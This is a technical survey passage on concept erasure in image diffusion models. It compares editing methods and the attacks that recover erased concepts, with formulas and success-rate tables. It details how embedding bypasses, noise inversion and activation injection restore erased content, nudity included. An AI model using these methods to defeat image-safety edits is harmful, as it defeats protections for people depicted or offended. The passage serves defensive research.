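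Tracing also doesn't reliably predict where an edit will work. Basu and colleagues found that the cross-attention layers were mostly not causal, yet UCE edits only those layers and still stops a concept's name from producing that concept.

The ability to draw the apple lies in the denoiser, as an additional test illustrates. The entire caption was replaced with noise in the later cross-attention layers, and a single layer of the denoiser was restored from the ordinary run. The right object still appeared, although the evidence is only a few example pictures.

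### Diff-QuickFix: UCE's equation inside the encoder

Basu and colleagues used their finding to design an edit, Diff-QuickFix, that changes one matrix. This is $W_{\text{out}}$, the last matrix in the first self-attention layer. To erase Van Gogh's style, a developer might pair "Van Gogh" with "painting". For each pair $i$, let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches $W_{\text{out}}$ from the erased caption, and $v_i$ the output that the old matrix, $W'_{\text{out}}$, gives for the replacement. The edit minimises

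$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W_{\text{out}}k_i-v_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert W_{\text{out}}-W'_{\text{out}}\rVert_2^2,$$

which has the exact solution

$$W_{\text{out}}=\Big(\lambda W'_{\text{out}}+\sum_{i}v_ik_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i}k_ik_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is the same as UCE's solution when the developer preserves only the coordinate axes. Since $v_i$ is $W'_{\text{out}}$ times some vector, the old matrix factors out here too, leaving an extra matrix near the start of the text encoder.

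The edit takes less than a second to compute. With 50 artists erased at once, the CLIP score between the images and the artists' names fell from 0.29 to 0.21. But the edit acts on particular words, so ordinary prompts without those words can still produce the concept. "Starry Night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style, because it shares no tokens with his name. When Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. They acknowledge that the concepts remain in the U-Net and that an optimised prompt might bring them back.

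### HiRM: change the first block, judge by the last

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, agree that the first block is the one to edit but measure the edit's success elsewhere. They cite earlier work which found that the encoder's first blocks produce a "bag of concepts" and that only the last blocks combine these into a coherent meaning. A loss on the first block's output therefore risks damaging features that many other concepts share.

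Their method, HiRM, trains only the weights of the first block but computes the loss at the output of the last:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert h_t^{(L)}-a\,\hat r_t\right\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's output at position $t$ of a prompt that contains the erased concept, $T$ is the number of positions, $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length 1, and $a$ sets how far to push. Training therefore makes the encoder turn the concept's name into noise. In a second version, HiRM-S, the target is the encoder's output for a broader term, such as "Painting" for "Van Gogh".

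An experiment on nudity prompts supports the choice of the last block. When Lee and colleagues applied the loss to the first block instead, the erasure became slightly stronger, but the CLIP score for ordinary captions fell from about 31 to 19. With the loss at the last block, it fell only to 30. These scores are on a scale 100 times the one used above.

On ordinary prompts, HiRM is not clearly better than Diff-QuickFix. In a benchmark of painting styles and objects, HiRM-S kept the erased concept out of 96.2% of images for both styles and objects, compared with 96.4% for styles and 94.0% for objects with Diff-QuickFix. But on models with nudity erased, the prompt search attack UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 53.5% of the time against Diff-QuickFix and 19.0% against HiRM-S.

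Lee and colleagues also used two tests from Lu and colleagues that intervene in a half-finished image. In one, the edited generator completed images that the original had started. A classifier recognised the erased object in 9.4% of these images with HiRM, compared with 42.7% with UCE. HiRM's low figure probably reflects the edited text embeddings, which steer the remaining steps away from the concept. It doesn't show that the denoiser has lost the concept, because HiRM leaves the denoiser unchanged.

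None of these tests used textual inversion or any other learned embedding, so HiRM's resistance to attackers who supply their own vectors is unmeasured. Its design implies, however, that it can't stop attackers who supply conditioning embeddings directly to the denoiser, because they bypass the edited text encoder.

### AdvUnlearn: train against an attacker

Neither Diff-QuickFix nor HiRM prepares for an attacker during training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, build one in. Their method, AdvUnlearn, is an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

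$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_{\text{u}}(\theta,c^{\text{adv}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{c'\,\text{near}\,c}\;\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c').$$

In the inner problem, the attacker keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for a modified prompt $c'$, close to the erased name $c$, that makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original does for the name. The attacker places a random vector in front of the name, at the word-embedding level, and adjusts it over 30 steps. In the outer problem, the defender applies ESD's loss to this attack prompt, so that the model learns to steer away from the concept even when it receives that prompt. A new attack then starts on the updated weights, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times.

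On its own, this training damaged the model's other images. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the defender's loss,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\tilde c)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

which penalises any change in the model's predictions for 243 harmless prompts $\tilde c$ of the form "a photo of" an object. The whole procedure is slow by the standards of concept erasure. At 79 seconds a cycle, it takes about 22 hours on one graphics card.

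Zhang and colleagues tried the same training separately on the text encoder and the denoiser. The table gives their results for removing nudity. FID measures how far the statistics of a model's ordinary images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

| Method | Part trained | Success of UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.2 |
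| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

The encoder clearly does better in this comparison. It also has fewer parameters to train, and Zhang and colleagues cite the causal tracing result as a further reason to prefer it. The edited encoder can also be used with other generators. It cut the attack's success rate from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a customised generator.

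But UnlearnDiffAtk searches for text, and every text prompt must pass through the encoder, so this kind of test favours a defence placed there. Developers can't use it to decide which part of the model to edit if attackers might supply their own embeddings.

Another of their results complicates the claim that a concept is localized in one layer. Training only the encoder's first layer gave satisfactory protection for objects and styles, as Basu and colleagues' work would suggest, but not for nudity, where resistance improved as they trained more layers. The layer that carries a concept under ordinary prompts is evidently not always the only one an attacker can use.

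### Two places to insert a vector

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the structure of all these edits explicit by writing the generator as $M=G\circ\tau$, where $\tau$ is the text encoder and $G$ is everything after it. The method trains the encoder until a second network can no longer tell the encoder's output for a prompt with the concept from its output for a similar, harmless prompt. The paper's analysis defines $h^*(z)$ as the probability that $G$ draws the concept when it receives the conditioning embeddings $z$. This function stays fixed because $G$ never changes.

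They prove that, under some technical conditions, the average chance of the concept appearing is limited by the chance for harmless prompts and a measure of how distinguishable the two kinds of output are. The guarantee covers an average over a chosen collection of prompts, but an attacker looks for the worst input, which may not resemble any of them.

Editing the text encoder may block a learned word embedding, because that embedding still passes through the encoder. An attacker who supplies a conditioning embedding bypasses the edit, since that embedding goes directly to the original denoiser.

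In the notation introduced earlier, this means that

$$C(M_{\text{edited}},\text{conditioning embeddings})=C(M_{\text{original}},\text{conditioning embeddings})$$

for every edit that changes only the encoder, however well it performs against prompts. The attack requires no search. The original CLIP encoder is public, so a tester can run it on "a photo of a church" and on the empty prompt, and pass both results to the denoiser. From the same starting noise, the edited generator then produces exactly the image that the original would have produced. Unlike the attack on UCE, this one needs no inverse matrix. The tester again supplies no picture of a church, so the ability to draw one must still be in the model.

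Beerens and colleagues make a similar observation about AdvUnlearn, the only one of the nine edits they tested that changes the encoder. An attack with conditioning embeddings only has to find an embedding that works on the original generator, and one certainly exists. Even so, their search did not always score higher on AdvUnlearn. Where it fell short, the search was at fault, because the generator could still produce the concept. Encoder-only edits are therefore a useful check on attacks. If a method that learns conditioning embeddings can't recover a concept here, its failures on other models are weak evidence that they have lost the concept.

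### What learned words recover from AdvUnlearn

There is no such shortcut for learned word embeddings, so the only way to find out how well the edited encoder resists them is to measure it. Zhang and colleagues tested their own models with Pham and colleagues' version of textual inversion. The table compares this attack with UnlearnDiffAtk, which can only add a few ordinary tokens.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion |
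|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |
| Nudity | 21.1% | 39.4% |

*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an attack that needs no text, repeated two of these comparisons and found a larger gap. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 2% of the time and textual inversion 44%. For nudity, the rates were 23.2% and 76.8%.

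The results for UnlearnDiffAtk are nearly the same in both studies, so the teams probably tested very similar edited models and got different results for textual inversion because they ran it differently. For Van Gogh's style, the gap between 28% and 44% could be chance. Xiang and colleagues learned the vector from six pictures and judged 50 generated images. If Zhang and colleagues also used 50, as seems likely from their round percentages, the results differ by only eight images. The gap for nudity (39.4% against 76.8%) is too large to be chance. One likely cause is that Xiang and colleagues learned the vector from images that correspond to their test prompts, which makes the test easier. Zhang and colleagues describe their example images too briefly for a proper comparison.

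Xiang and colleagues report that the learned words for Van Gogh mostly produced portraits of him, not other subjects painted in his style, so the 44% figure depends on how the style classifier treats such portraits. They also report no result for textual inversion on the unedited model, so it is unclear how close 44% comes to full recovery.

Learned words still work against AdvUnlearn, even though it trained against learned vectors. One explanation is that its practice attacker was much weaker than textual inversion. The practice attacker had 30 steps and always kept the concept's name in the prompt, whereas textual inversion took 1,000 steps in Xiang and colleagues' tests and, for styles and objects, left the name out. *SuMa* (2025), which presents a later erasure method, attributes the difference to the size of the search space. It notes that AdvUnlearn remains vulnerable to a new learned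 token, which need not match any combination of existing ones. The encoder can probably block only so much, because it must still produce usable embeddings for cathedrals, castles and swirling skies, and some inputs may lead from those to the erased concept.

Zhang and colleagues consider the higher success rates unsurprising because textual inversion can represent objects that a model never saw in training. This is a fair objection to embedding attacks in general, but it is weak for AdvUnlearn because the denoiser did see churches in training and the edit didn't change it. A learned word that brings churches back bypasses the encoder and uses an ability the denoiser already had.

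The gap between text and embedding attacks is also smaller than these figures suggest, because UnlearnDiffAtk adds only three tokens to the prompt for styles and objects. RECORD, which Beerens and colleagues allowed 64 tokens, recovered Van Gogh's style from AdvUnlearn in 33.0% of images and churches in 57.0%, up from 0.8% and 1.6% without an attack. Different classifiers judged the images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with those above. Still, they suggest that much of AdvUnlearn's apparent strength against text came from testing it with short additions to a prompt.

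### Generators with two text encoders

Flux processes each prompt with both CLIP and T5, an encoder from language modelling. Lee and colleagues replaced its CLIP encoder with one that HiRM had edited to remove nudity, and left T5 and the denoiser unchanged. They then tested the model on Ring-A-Bell, a published set of 95 adversarial text prompts. The attack succeeded with 36 of the prompts (37.9%), down from 84 (88.4%) before the replacement.

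On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CLIP is the only text encoder, the same kind of edit took the same attack from 95.8% to 0.0%. Diff-QuickFix shows a similar pattern, with 6.3% on Stable Diffusion and 57.9% on Flux. The obvious explanation is that T5 still passes on what the edited CLIP encoder no longer does, but Lee and colleagues did not edit or disable T5 to check, and Flux differs from Stable Diffusion in many other ways.

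Combining an edited text encoder with an edited denoiser can block more attacks than editing the denoiser alone. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 29.5% of the time against EraseAnything, an edit designed for Flux's denoiser. Adding HiRM's encoder cut the rate to 3.2%, or three prompts out of 95, and ordinary images matched their captions as well as before. Adding the encoder to ESD's edit of Flux cut the rate from 41.1% to 12.6%. But on a Flux model edited with Ablating Concepts, adding HiRM slightly raised the success rate of another set of adversarial prompts, MMA-Diffusion, from 3.2% to 4.4%.

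These results cover only fixed lists of text prompts. Lee and colleagues tested Flux with Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and a collection of ordinary risky prompts, none of which adapts to the edited model. They did not test it with UnlearnDiffAtk, textual inversion or a search for conditioning embeddings. An attacker who supplied conditioning embeddings would bypass both CLIP and T5, so combining HiRM with EraseAnything would give no more resistance than EraseAnything alone.

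## Recovery without any text: starting noise, partial images and internal activations

An attacker who supplies embeddings uses the denoiser's text input, but the denoiser also takes a noisy latent and can run on an empty prompt. Most erasure methods target the model's response to a concept's name, so several groups have tried to recover erased concepts by changing the starting noise, the half-finished image or the activations between layers. These probes can bypass edits to the text encoder and many edits to cross-attention. However, some of them supply a complete picture of the concept, which makes a recovery hard to interpret.

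### Running the generator backwards

TINA, the text-free attack by Xiang and colleagues, searches for a starting latent from which the edited model draws a given picture under an empty prompt. It relies on DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, so the starting latent fully determines the image. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ measure how much of the picture survives at step $t$ (1 for a clean image, nearly 0 for pure noise), and let $\epsilon_t$ stand for the prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$. Each DDIM step estimates the finished latent and then moves to the next, lower noise level:

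$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_t.$$

DDIM inversion runs this the other way, from a finished picture back to noise. Solving for $z_t$ gives

$$z_t=C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on the noise schedule. The unknown $z_t$ appears on both sides. Ordinary inversion avoids the problem by using the prediction for the latent it already has, $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t-1,\varnothing)$, because neighbouring steps usually have similar predictions. Each step adds a small error, and the errors build up over 50 steps. Xiang and colleagues argue that they build up faster under an empty prompt, because no text constrains the predictions. The picture then comes back with roughly the right layout but blurred, and a Van Gogh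 loses its brushwork. Adding the concept's name doesn't help, because the edit then steers the picture away from the concept.

TINA corrects the error at every step. It starts from the ordinary estimate of $z_t$ and adjusts it 25 times by gradient descent to reduce

$$\left\lVert C_1z_{t-1}+C_2\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\right\rVert_2^2.$$

When this reaches zero, $z_t$ is a fixed point, meaning that putting it into the right-hand side of the equation returns the same $z_t$. A DDIM step from there leads exactly back to $z_{t-1}$. On an ESD model with tench (a fish) erased, a classifier found the fish in 70% of outputs with the full correction, 46% with too few adjustments, and 30% with ordinary inversion guided by the fish's name.

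The target pictures came from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table compares TINA's success rates for tench with those of two text-based attacks. EraseDiff and SalUn are general unlearning methods that also work on image generators, and STEREO is an edit trained against adversarial inputs.

| Edit | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned word | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 46% | 40% | 70% |
| EraseDiff | 2% | 34% | 68% |
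| SalUn | 12% | 58% | 72% |
| ScissorHands | 6% | 0% | 78% |
| STEREO | 2% | 2% | 72% |

For Van Gogh's style, TINA succeeded 70% to 80% of the time against seven edits and 44% of the time against STEREO. For nudity, it succeeded 71% to 98% of the time across eight edits. Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods only obscure concepts and leave the visual knowledge in place.

Inversion attacks on erased models are older than TINA. Lu and colleagues note that *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky et al., 2024) had already used one to find starting latents that reconstruct erased concepts.

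### What a starting latent can carry

TINA's rates for tench differ by only ten percentage points across five very different edits, while the learned word's rates range from 0% to 58%. TINA's rates may be so similar because all five edits left the model's ability to draw the fish largely intact, or because inversion can rebuild almost any picture, even one the model could not have drawn unaided.

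TINA supplies the whole target picture through its starting latent. This latent has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the picture's own latent, so the whole picture fits in it. A full set of conditioning embeddings has even more numbers, but they affect the image only through cross-attention, whereas the denoiser turns the starting latent itself into the image. A learned word can also produce churches in new scenes, while TINA's latent is fitted to one picture and tested only on reproducing that picture.

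There is also a mathematical reason to expect success. With many small steps, DDIM approaches a smooth flow that can run in either direction. Every image latent then has a starting latent that leads to it, whatever the image shows, so the existence of such a latent is not evidence that the model retained the concept. A starting latent that resembled the random noise the model normally starts from would be more informative, because the model might then also generate the concept by chance.

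Xiang and colleagues demonstrate the problem in their follow-up paper, which introduces TINA+. They ran the original TINA attack on an untrained U-Net with random weights, and it still "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and a celebrity's face in 88%. Ordinary DDIM inversion reached 48% and 86%.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a denoiser always predicts zero noise. Inversion then only shrinks the picture a little at each step and ends with

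$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0,$$

a faint copy of the original at less than a tenth of its strength. Generation divides by the same factor and restores the picture perfectly. The denoiser has contributed nothing. A real untrained network is messier, but Xiang and colleagues observed the same symptom in theirs: the latents shrank during inversion when they should have grown towards the size of random noise.

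The untrained network's 60% is higher than TINA's 44% against STEREO. If the untrained network were the never-trained baseline, STEREO would count as having removed Van Gogh's style. That would be weak evidence of removal, since a network that can't draw anything is hardly comparable to Stable Diffusion. But because an untrained network can reach 60%, the original TINA rates can't establish that the style survived either.

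TINA+ adds two safeguards. It skips the first 10% of the inversion, where the noise is so weak that small numerical errors matter most, and starts instead from the picture with random noise mixed in. It also checks the squared length of each latent, which the paper calls its energy. If a latent $z_t$ really consisted of the picture plus random noise, its expected energy would be

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert_2^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D,$$

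where $D$ is 16,384. TINA+ penalises a latent whose energy falls more than ten standard deviations below $m_t$. With both safeguards, its success rate on the untrained network fell to zero for the style and for the face. The mixed-in noise alone left rates of 28% and 60%, so the energy penalty was essential.

On edited models, TINA+ remained about as successful as TINA. The table gives TINA+'s results for four objects, with 50 target pictures each. AdvUnlearn does not change the denoiser, so the results in its column are close to what they would be for the unedited model.

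| Object | AdvUnlearn | ESD | EraseDiff | ScissorHands | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 92% | 90% | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 80% | 74% | 76% | 84% | 66% |
| Parachute | 88% | 84% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Tench | 80% | 64% | 78% | 80% | 66% |

ScissorHands, which is known to lower image quality, scores almost the same as AdvUnlearn. Either it left all four objects intact, or the probe hardly depends on whether the denoiser can draw them. STEREO scores 8 to 14 points lower than AdvUnlearn on every object, so some changes to the denoiser do affect the probe. The lower scores may reflect general damage, however, since Lu and colleagues found that STEREO also makes the model worse at unrelated concepts. Inverting pictures of unrelated objects through the same edited model would help to distinguish general damage from removal of the four objects.

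The energy penalty rules out the faint-copy shortcut but not every way of storing a picture in the noise, because it measures only a latent's length and not the pattern inside it. It is also lenient. Its margin of ten standard deviations is about 11% of the expected energy for pure noise, and a random draw would almost never fall that far below. A starting latent can therefore pass the test and still be very unlike anything the model would normally start from.

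A better control would be a denoiser trained on many pictures but none of the erased concept. Such a model can draw walls, towers and windows, and it might rebuild a church from a detailed enough starting latent. Neither TINA paper includes this test, and TINA+ tried its untrained network only on the style and the face, not on objects. Xiang and colleagues could have run a partial version of the test. They extended their experiments to PixArt, which uses a transformer as its denoiser, and switched from tench to parachutes because PixArt could not generate tench. TINA+ then recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 attempts after an ESD edit. If they had also inverted pictures of tench through the unedited PixArt, a high success rate would have strongly supported the objection and a low one would have favoured their own reading, although a model trained on pictures of tench may still fail to draw one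 on request.

Xiang and colleagues also found that the starting latents for four erased objects look alike in a two-dimensional plot, but the activations they cause deep inside an ESD model form a separate cluster for each object. This shows that the network processes the latents differently, but not that it could generate the objects unaided. Each latent already determines a picture of one of the objects, and a network can distinguish kinds of pictures without being able to create them.

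### Changing the noise but keeping the prompt

IVO, the attack in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, also starts from a picture of the erased concept, but it keeps the concept's name in the prompt. The edit therefore still acts against the attack. The tester inverts a reference picture through the original model, not the edited one, and then adjusts the resulting latent $z_T$ to minimise

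$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_T,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T,t,c)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_T,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_T^{(0)},t,\varnothing)\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term brings the edited model's prediction for the prompt closer to the original model's. The second keeps it near the original model's unprompted prediction for the first latent, $z_T^{(0)}$, so the picture doesn't drift too far. IVO thus supplies a whole reference picture and the original model's response to the concept.

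On Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over six concepts, IVO succeeded on 94.2% of prompts against ESD, 86.5% against UCE, 59.6% against STEREO and 57.5% against AdvUnlearn. The lowest rate, 43.5%, was against CeFlune, an edit that the same paper proposes. These rates vary much more than TINA's, probably in part because IVO uses a prompt, which the edits can act on.

These rates come from generous scoring. For each prompt, the attack makes six images from each of five reference pictures, one before the search and one after each of five updates, and it succeeds if a detector finds the concept in any of the 30. Even on ordinary prompts, 1.5% to 17% of images from AdvUnlearn still contained the erased concept, depending on which concept it was. If tries were independent, 30 random starts would succeed on about 70% of prompts on average, compared with IVO's 57.5%. The true figure for random starts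 is probably lower because the edit's failures tend to cluster on certain prompts, but IVO's result isn't clearly better than repeated random tries. For ESD, the same calculation gives 79%, so IVO's 94.2% is better evidence that the search helps.

### Finishing a picture that the original model began

Lu and colleagues used three probes that don't require searching for a vector. In the first, inpainting, they hid part of a picture and had the edited model fill the gap. The Task Vector method trains a copy of the model to draw a concept more often, then subtracts the weight change from the original. A model edited this way had resisted textual inversion, but it filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

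The inpainting scores are less informative than that example. A classifier found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the pictures completed by edited models, compared with 77.7% for the unedited one. But the classifier was given the whole picture, so it could have recognised a church from the visible part alone. Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for just the hidden area, which were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. This is a fairer measure, though it is unclear what a model that had never seen the concept would score, since it could still use the colours and edges around the hidden area.

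In the second probe, completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model runs the rest. The third, the noise probe, adds extra random noise after every step so that the image can leave the path set by the edit. The tester runs this probe several times at seven noise levels and keeps the image with the highest CLIP score for the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. RECE repeats UCE's edit on embeddings that still bring the concept back.

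| Edit | Concept's name only | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Noise probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

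The unedited model scored 78.0%, so UCE recovers most of its original performance with a ten-step start. STEREO never produced the concept from its name, but with this start it produces the concept in about a fifth of the images.

Completion supplies less than TINA does, but still a good deal. By the tenth step, the original model may have settled the rough layout of the picture, leaving the edited model to add the detail. Gradient ascent's 3.2% shows that a ten-step start doesn't guarantee that the concept appears in the final image. The rate could be low because the model lost the concept or because gradient ascent damaged the model broadly. This test also needs a comparison with a trained model that has never seen the concept, because such a model might turn the outline of a church into something that a classifier accepts as a church.

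The noise probe uses only the concept's name and a choice among several results, without a picture or learned vector. Choosing the best of several images can exaggerate how often the concept appears, but it can't give the model the ability to draw a church. Recovery with this probe is therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than the higher rates from TINA. However, the extra noise explains only part of the recovery, because a standard sampler with an ordinary amount of randomness already produced the concept in 18.3% of UCE's images, 20.6% of ESD-x's and 13.8% of ESD-u's. Some of the apparent success of these edits came from testing them with a sampler that has no randomness.

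Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the concept a chance of reappearing. The proof assumes that weak traces of the concept remain in the model, so it isn't evidence that they do.

How the edits rank in strength depends on the probe. STEREO resists added noise better than Task Vector but is less resistant to a ten-step start, so a ranking of the two based on one probe would be wrong for the other.

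### Injecting a direction between the layers

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the denoiser without changing the weights or the prompt. Their five-step method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

1. The tester writes pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other.
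2. The tester finds the three blocks of the U-Net, out of 38, where the original model responds most to the difference.
3. For each block, the tester trains a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations only.
4. The tester selects ten features per block that respond strongly to the concept in the original model and more weakly in the edited one.
5. While the edited model generates an image, the program adds the original model's average response on those features to the activations.

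The last step amounts to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\sigma\odot(W_d\,\pi),$$

where $h$ is the activation at one position, $\pi$ holds the original model's values for the chosen features, $W_d$ turns features back into activations, $\sigma$ restores their usual scale, the symbol $\odot$ means multiplying number by number, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The addition is the same for every prompt, starting noise, position and step. Shi and colleagues choose $\alpha$ on one group of scenes and test on another. As a control, they move the same values, in shuffled order, to equally many other features. If any disturbance of that kind could bring the concept back, the random direction would do so too.

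For cats erased with UCE, the chosen direction restored cats in 76% of test images, while the random direction restored them in none. For Monet's style, the chosen direction scored 0% under all six edits. Overall, recovery met Shi and colleagues' criterion in 26 of the 28 combinations that paired an edit with an object or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 that paired an edit with a style or copyrighted concept.

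This test supplies much less information than TINA does. It uses no picture, only a fixed direction for each of three blocks, built from 30 features. But the direction carries the original model's response to "cat", and Shi and colleagues found that such a direction can produce a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They therefore claim only that the edited model responds to the supplied direction, and leave open how much it retained. The random control rules out a general effect of disturbing the activations, but not the possibility that the direction supplies part of the cat.

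The 76% is also on the high side, because Shi and colleagues ran each audit with two rules for choosing blocks and reported the better result. They had also looked at some of the test scenes during development. When they fixed the direction before generating new scenes, that direction restored cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random direction. The difference is smaller than the 20-point margin they had required for a recovery. Fragments such as cat fur without a cat can also raise a detector's score. In a separate sample judged by three people, 10 of 20 images with the chosen direction showed a recognisable cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 with the random one.

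UCE is a good check on this probe because its equation implies that the denoiser can nearly always still draw the erased concept. The results of 7 out of 48 for cats and 0% for Monet's style therefore almost certainly understate what remains. In another comparison, features chosen by a different rule brought cats back in 21 of 48 images, against 8 of 48 for the features SAE-Audit chose. Monet's brushwork also came back when Shi and colleagues added the average difference between the original model's activations for the two kinds of prompt, without reducing it to a few features. His style may be spread over too many features for ten per block to capture.

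## Erasure trained to withstand learned embeddings

During training, a defender can run the attacker's search for embeddings that bring a concept back, and erase those as well. *Receler* (2023) alternated between erasing a concept and learning prompts that revive it, and AdvUnlearn did the same with the text encoder. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the common scheme as alternating between finding an embedding that revives the concept and changing the weights to block it. Methods differ in how thoroughly they search for these embeddings and in what they do with the ones they find.

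### STEREO: collect the embeddings, then erase once

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) trains against an attacker that runs textual inversion in full. Its first stage erases the concept's name from the denoiser with a loss much like ESD's, learns a new word that restores the concept, erases that word too, and repeats. Each search for a new word takes 3,000 steps and uses pictures generated by the original model. Erasing a list of synonyms can't replace this search. In a test that erased only synonyms for "church", a learned word still brought churches back.

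All this erasing ruins the model's other images, so the second stage discards the edited weights and keeps only the learned words. It starts again from the original denoiser and trains it towards the target

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,t,\varnothing)+g(a)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}g(p_i^{*}).$$

Here $g(p)$ is the rescaled difference that prompt $p$ makes to the original model's prediction, and the $p_i^{*}$ are prompts containing the learned words. The anchor prompt $a$ puts the concept in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Adding the anchor and subtracting the parachute should leave roughly the sky. The language model GPT-4 wrote 200 anchors for each concept.

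Srivatsan and colleagues then attacked the finished model with newly learned words, fitted to different pictures. With tench erased, the fish appeared in 9.8% of STEREO's images, compared with 91.0% to 96.2% for four other edited models and 97.2% for the unedited model. For Van Gogh's style, the rate was 17.0%, compared with 51.8% to 95.6% for the other four and 68.0% for the unedited model. These rates depend heavily on how the tester runs the attack. The tench appeared in 91.0% of AdvUnlearn's images in this test, but AdvUnlearn's developers measured 24% when they attacked their tench edit with a learned word.

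In further tests on models with nudity erased, the first stage alone left the learned-word attack with a 54.7% success rate and raised FID, the distance from real photographs, from 14.1 to 50.3. The complete method, which includes the second stage, reduced those figures to 4.2% and 15.7. The second stage needs the learned words. With only the concept's name in the sum, the attack succeeded 46.3% of the time, and adding one learned word cut that to 8.4%. The variety of anchors mattered about as much, since the attack succeeded 41.1% of the time with a single anchor instead of 200.

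### RECE: the reviving embedding in closed form

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replace the search with an equation. Their method, RECE, begins with a UCE edit, which turns each key or value matrix $W_{\text{old}}$ into $W_{\text{new}}$. It then looks for an embedding $c'$ to which the new matrices respond as the old ones did to the concept's name $c$:

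$$\min_{c'}\sum_{l}\lVert W_{\text{new}}^{(l)}c'-W_{\text{old}}^{(l)}c\rVert_2^2,$$

where $l$ runs over the edited matrices. The solution is

$$c'=\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{new}}^{(l)T}W_{\text{new}}^{(l)}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{new}}^{(l)T}W_{\text{old}}^{(l)}\Big)c.$$

RECE applies UCE's formula to $c'$, derives the next reviving embedding from the edited weights, and repeats. The whole edit takes 3.4 seconds and changes 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters.

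The solution is a familiar one. Every matrix that UCE produces equals $W_{\text{old}}M$ with the same $M$, and substituting this into the formula cancels everything except $M^{-1}c$ (as long as the inverses exist). RECE thus erases the very embedding that showed the concept was still in the model after UCE. But the erasing step is UCE's again, so after $k$ rounds each matrix has the form

$$W=W_{\text{old}}M_1M_2\cdots M_k.$$

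If each factor has an inverse, the product does too, so some other embedding still restores the concept. This conclusion follows from Gong and colleagues' formulas, though they don't draw it themselves.

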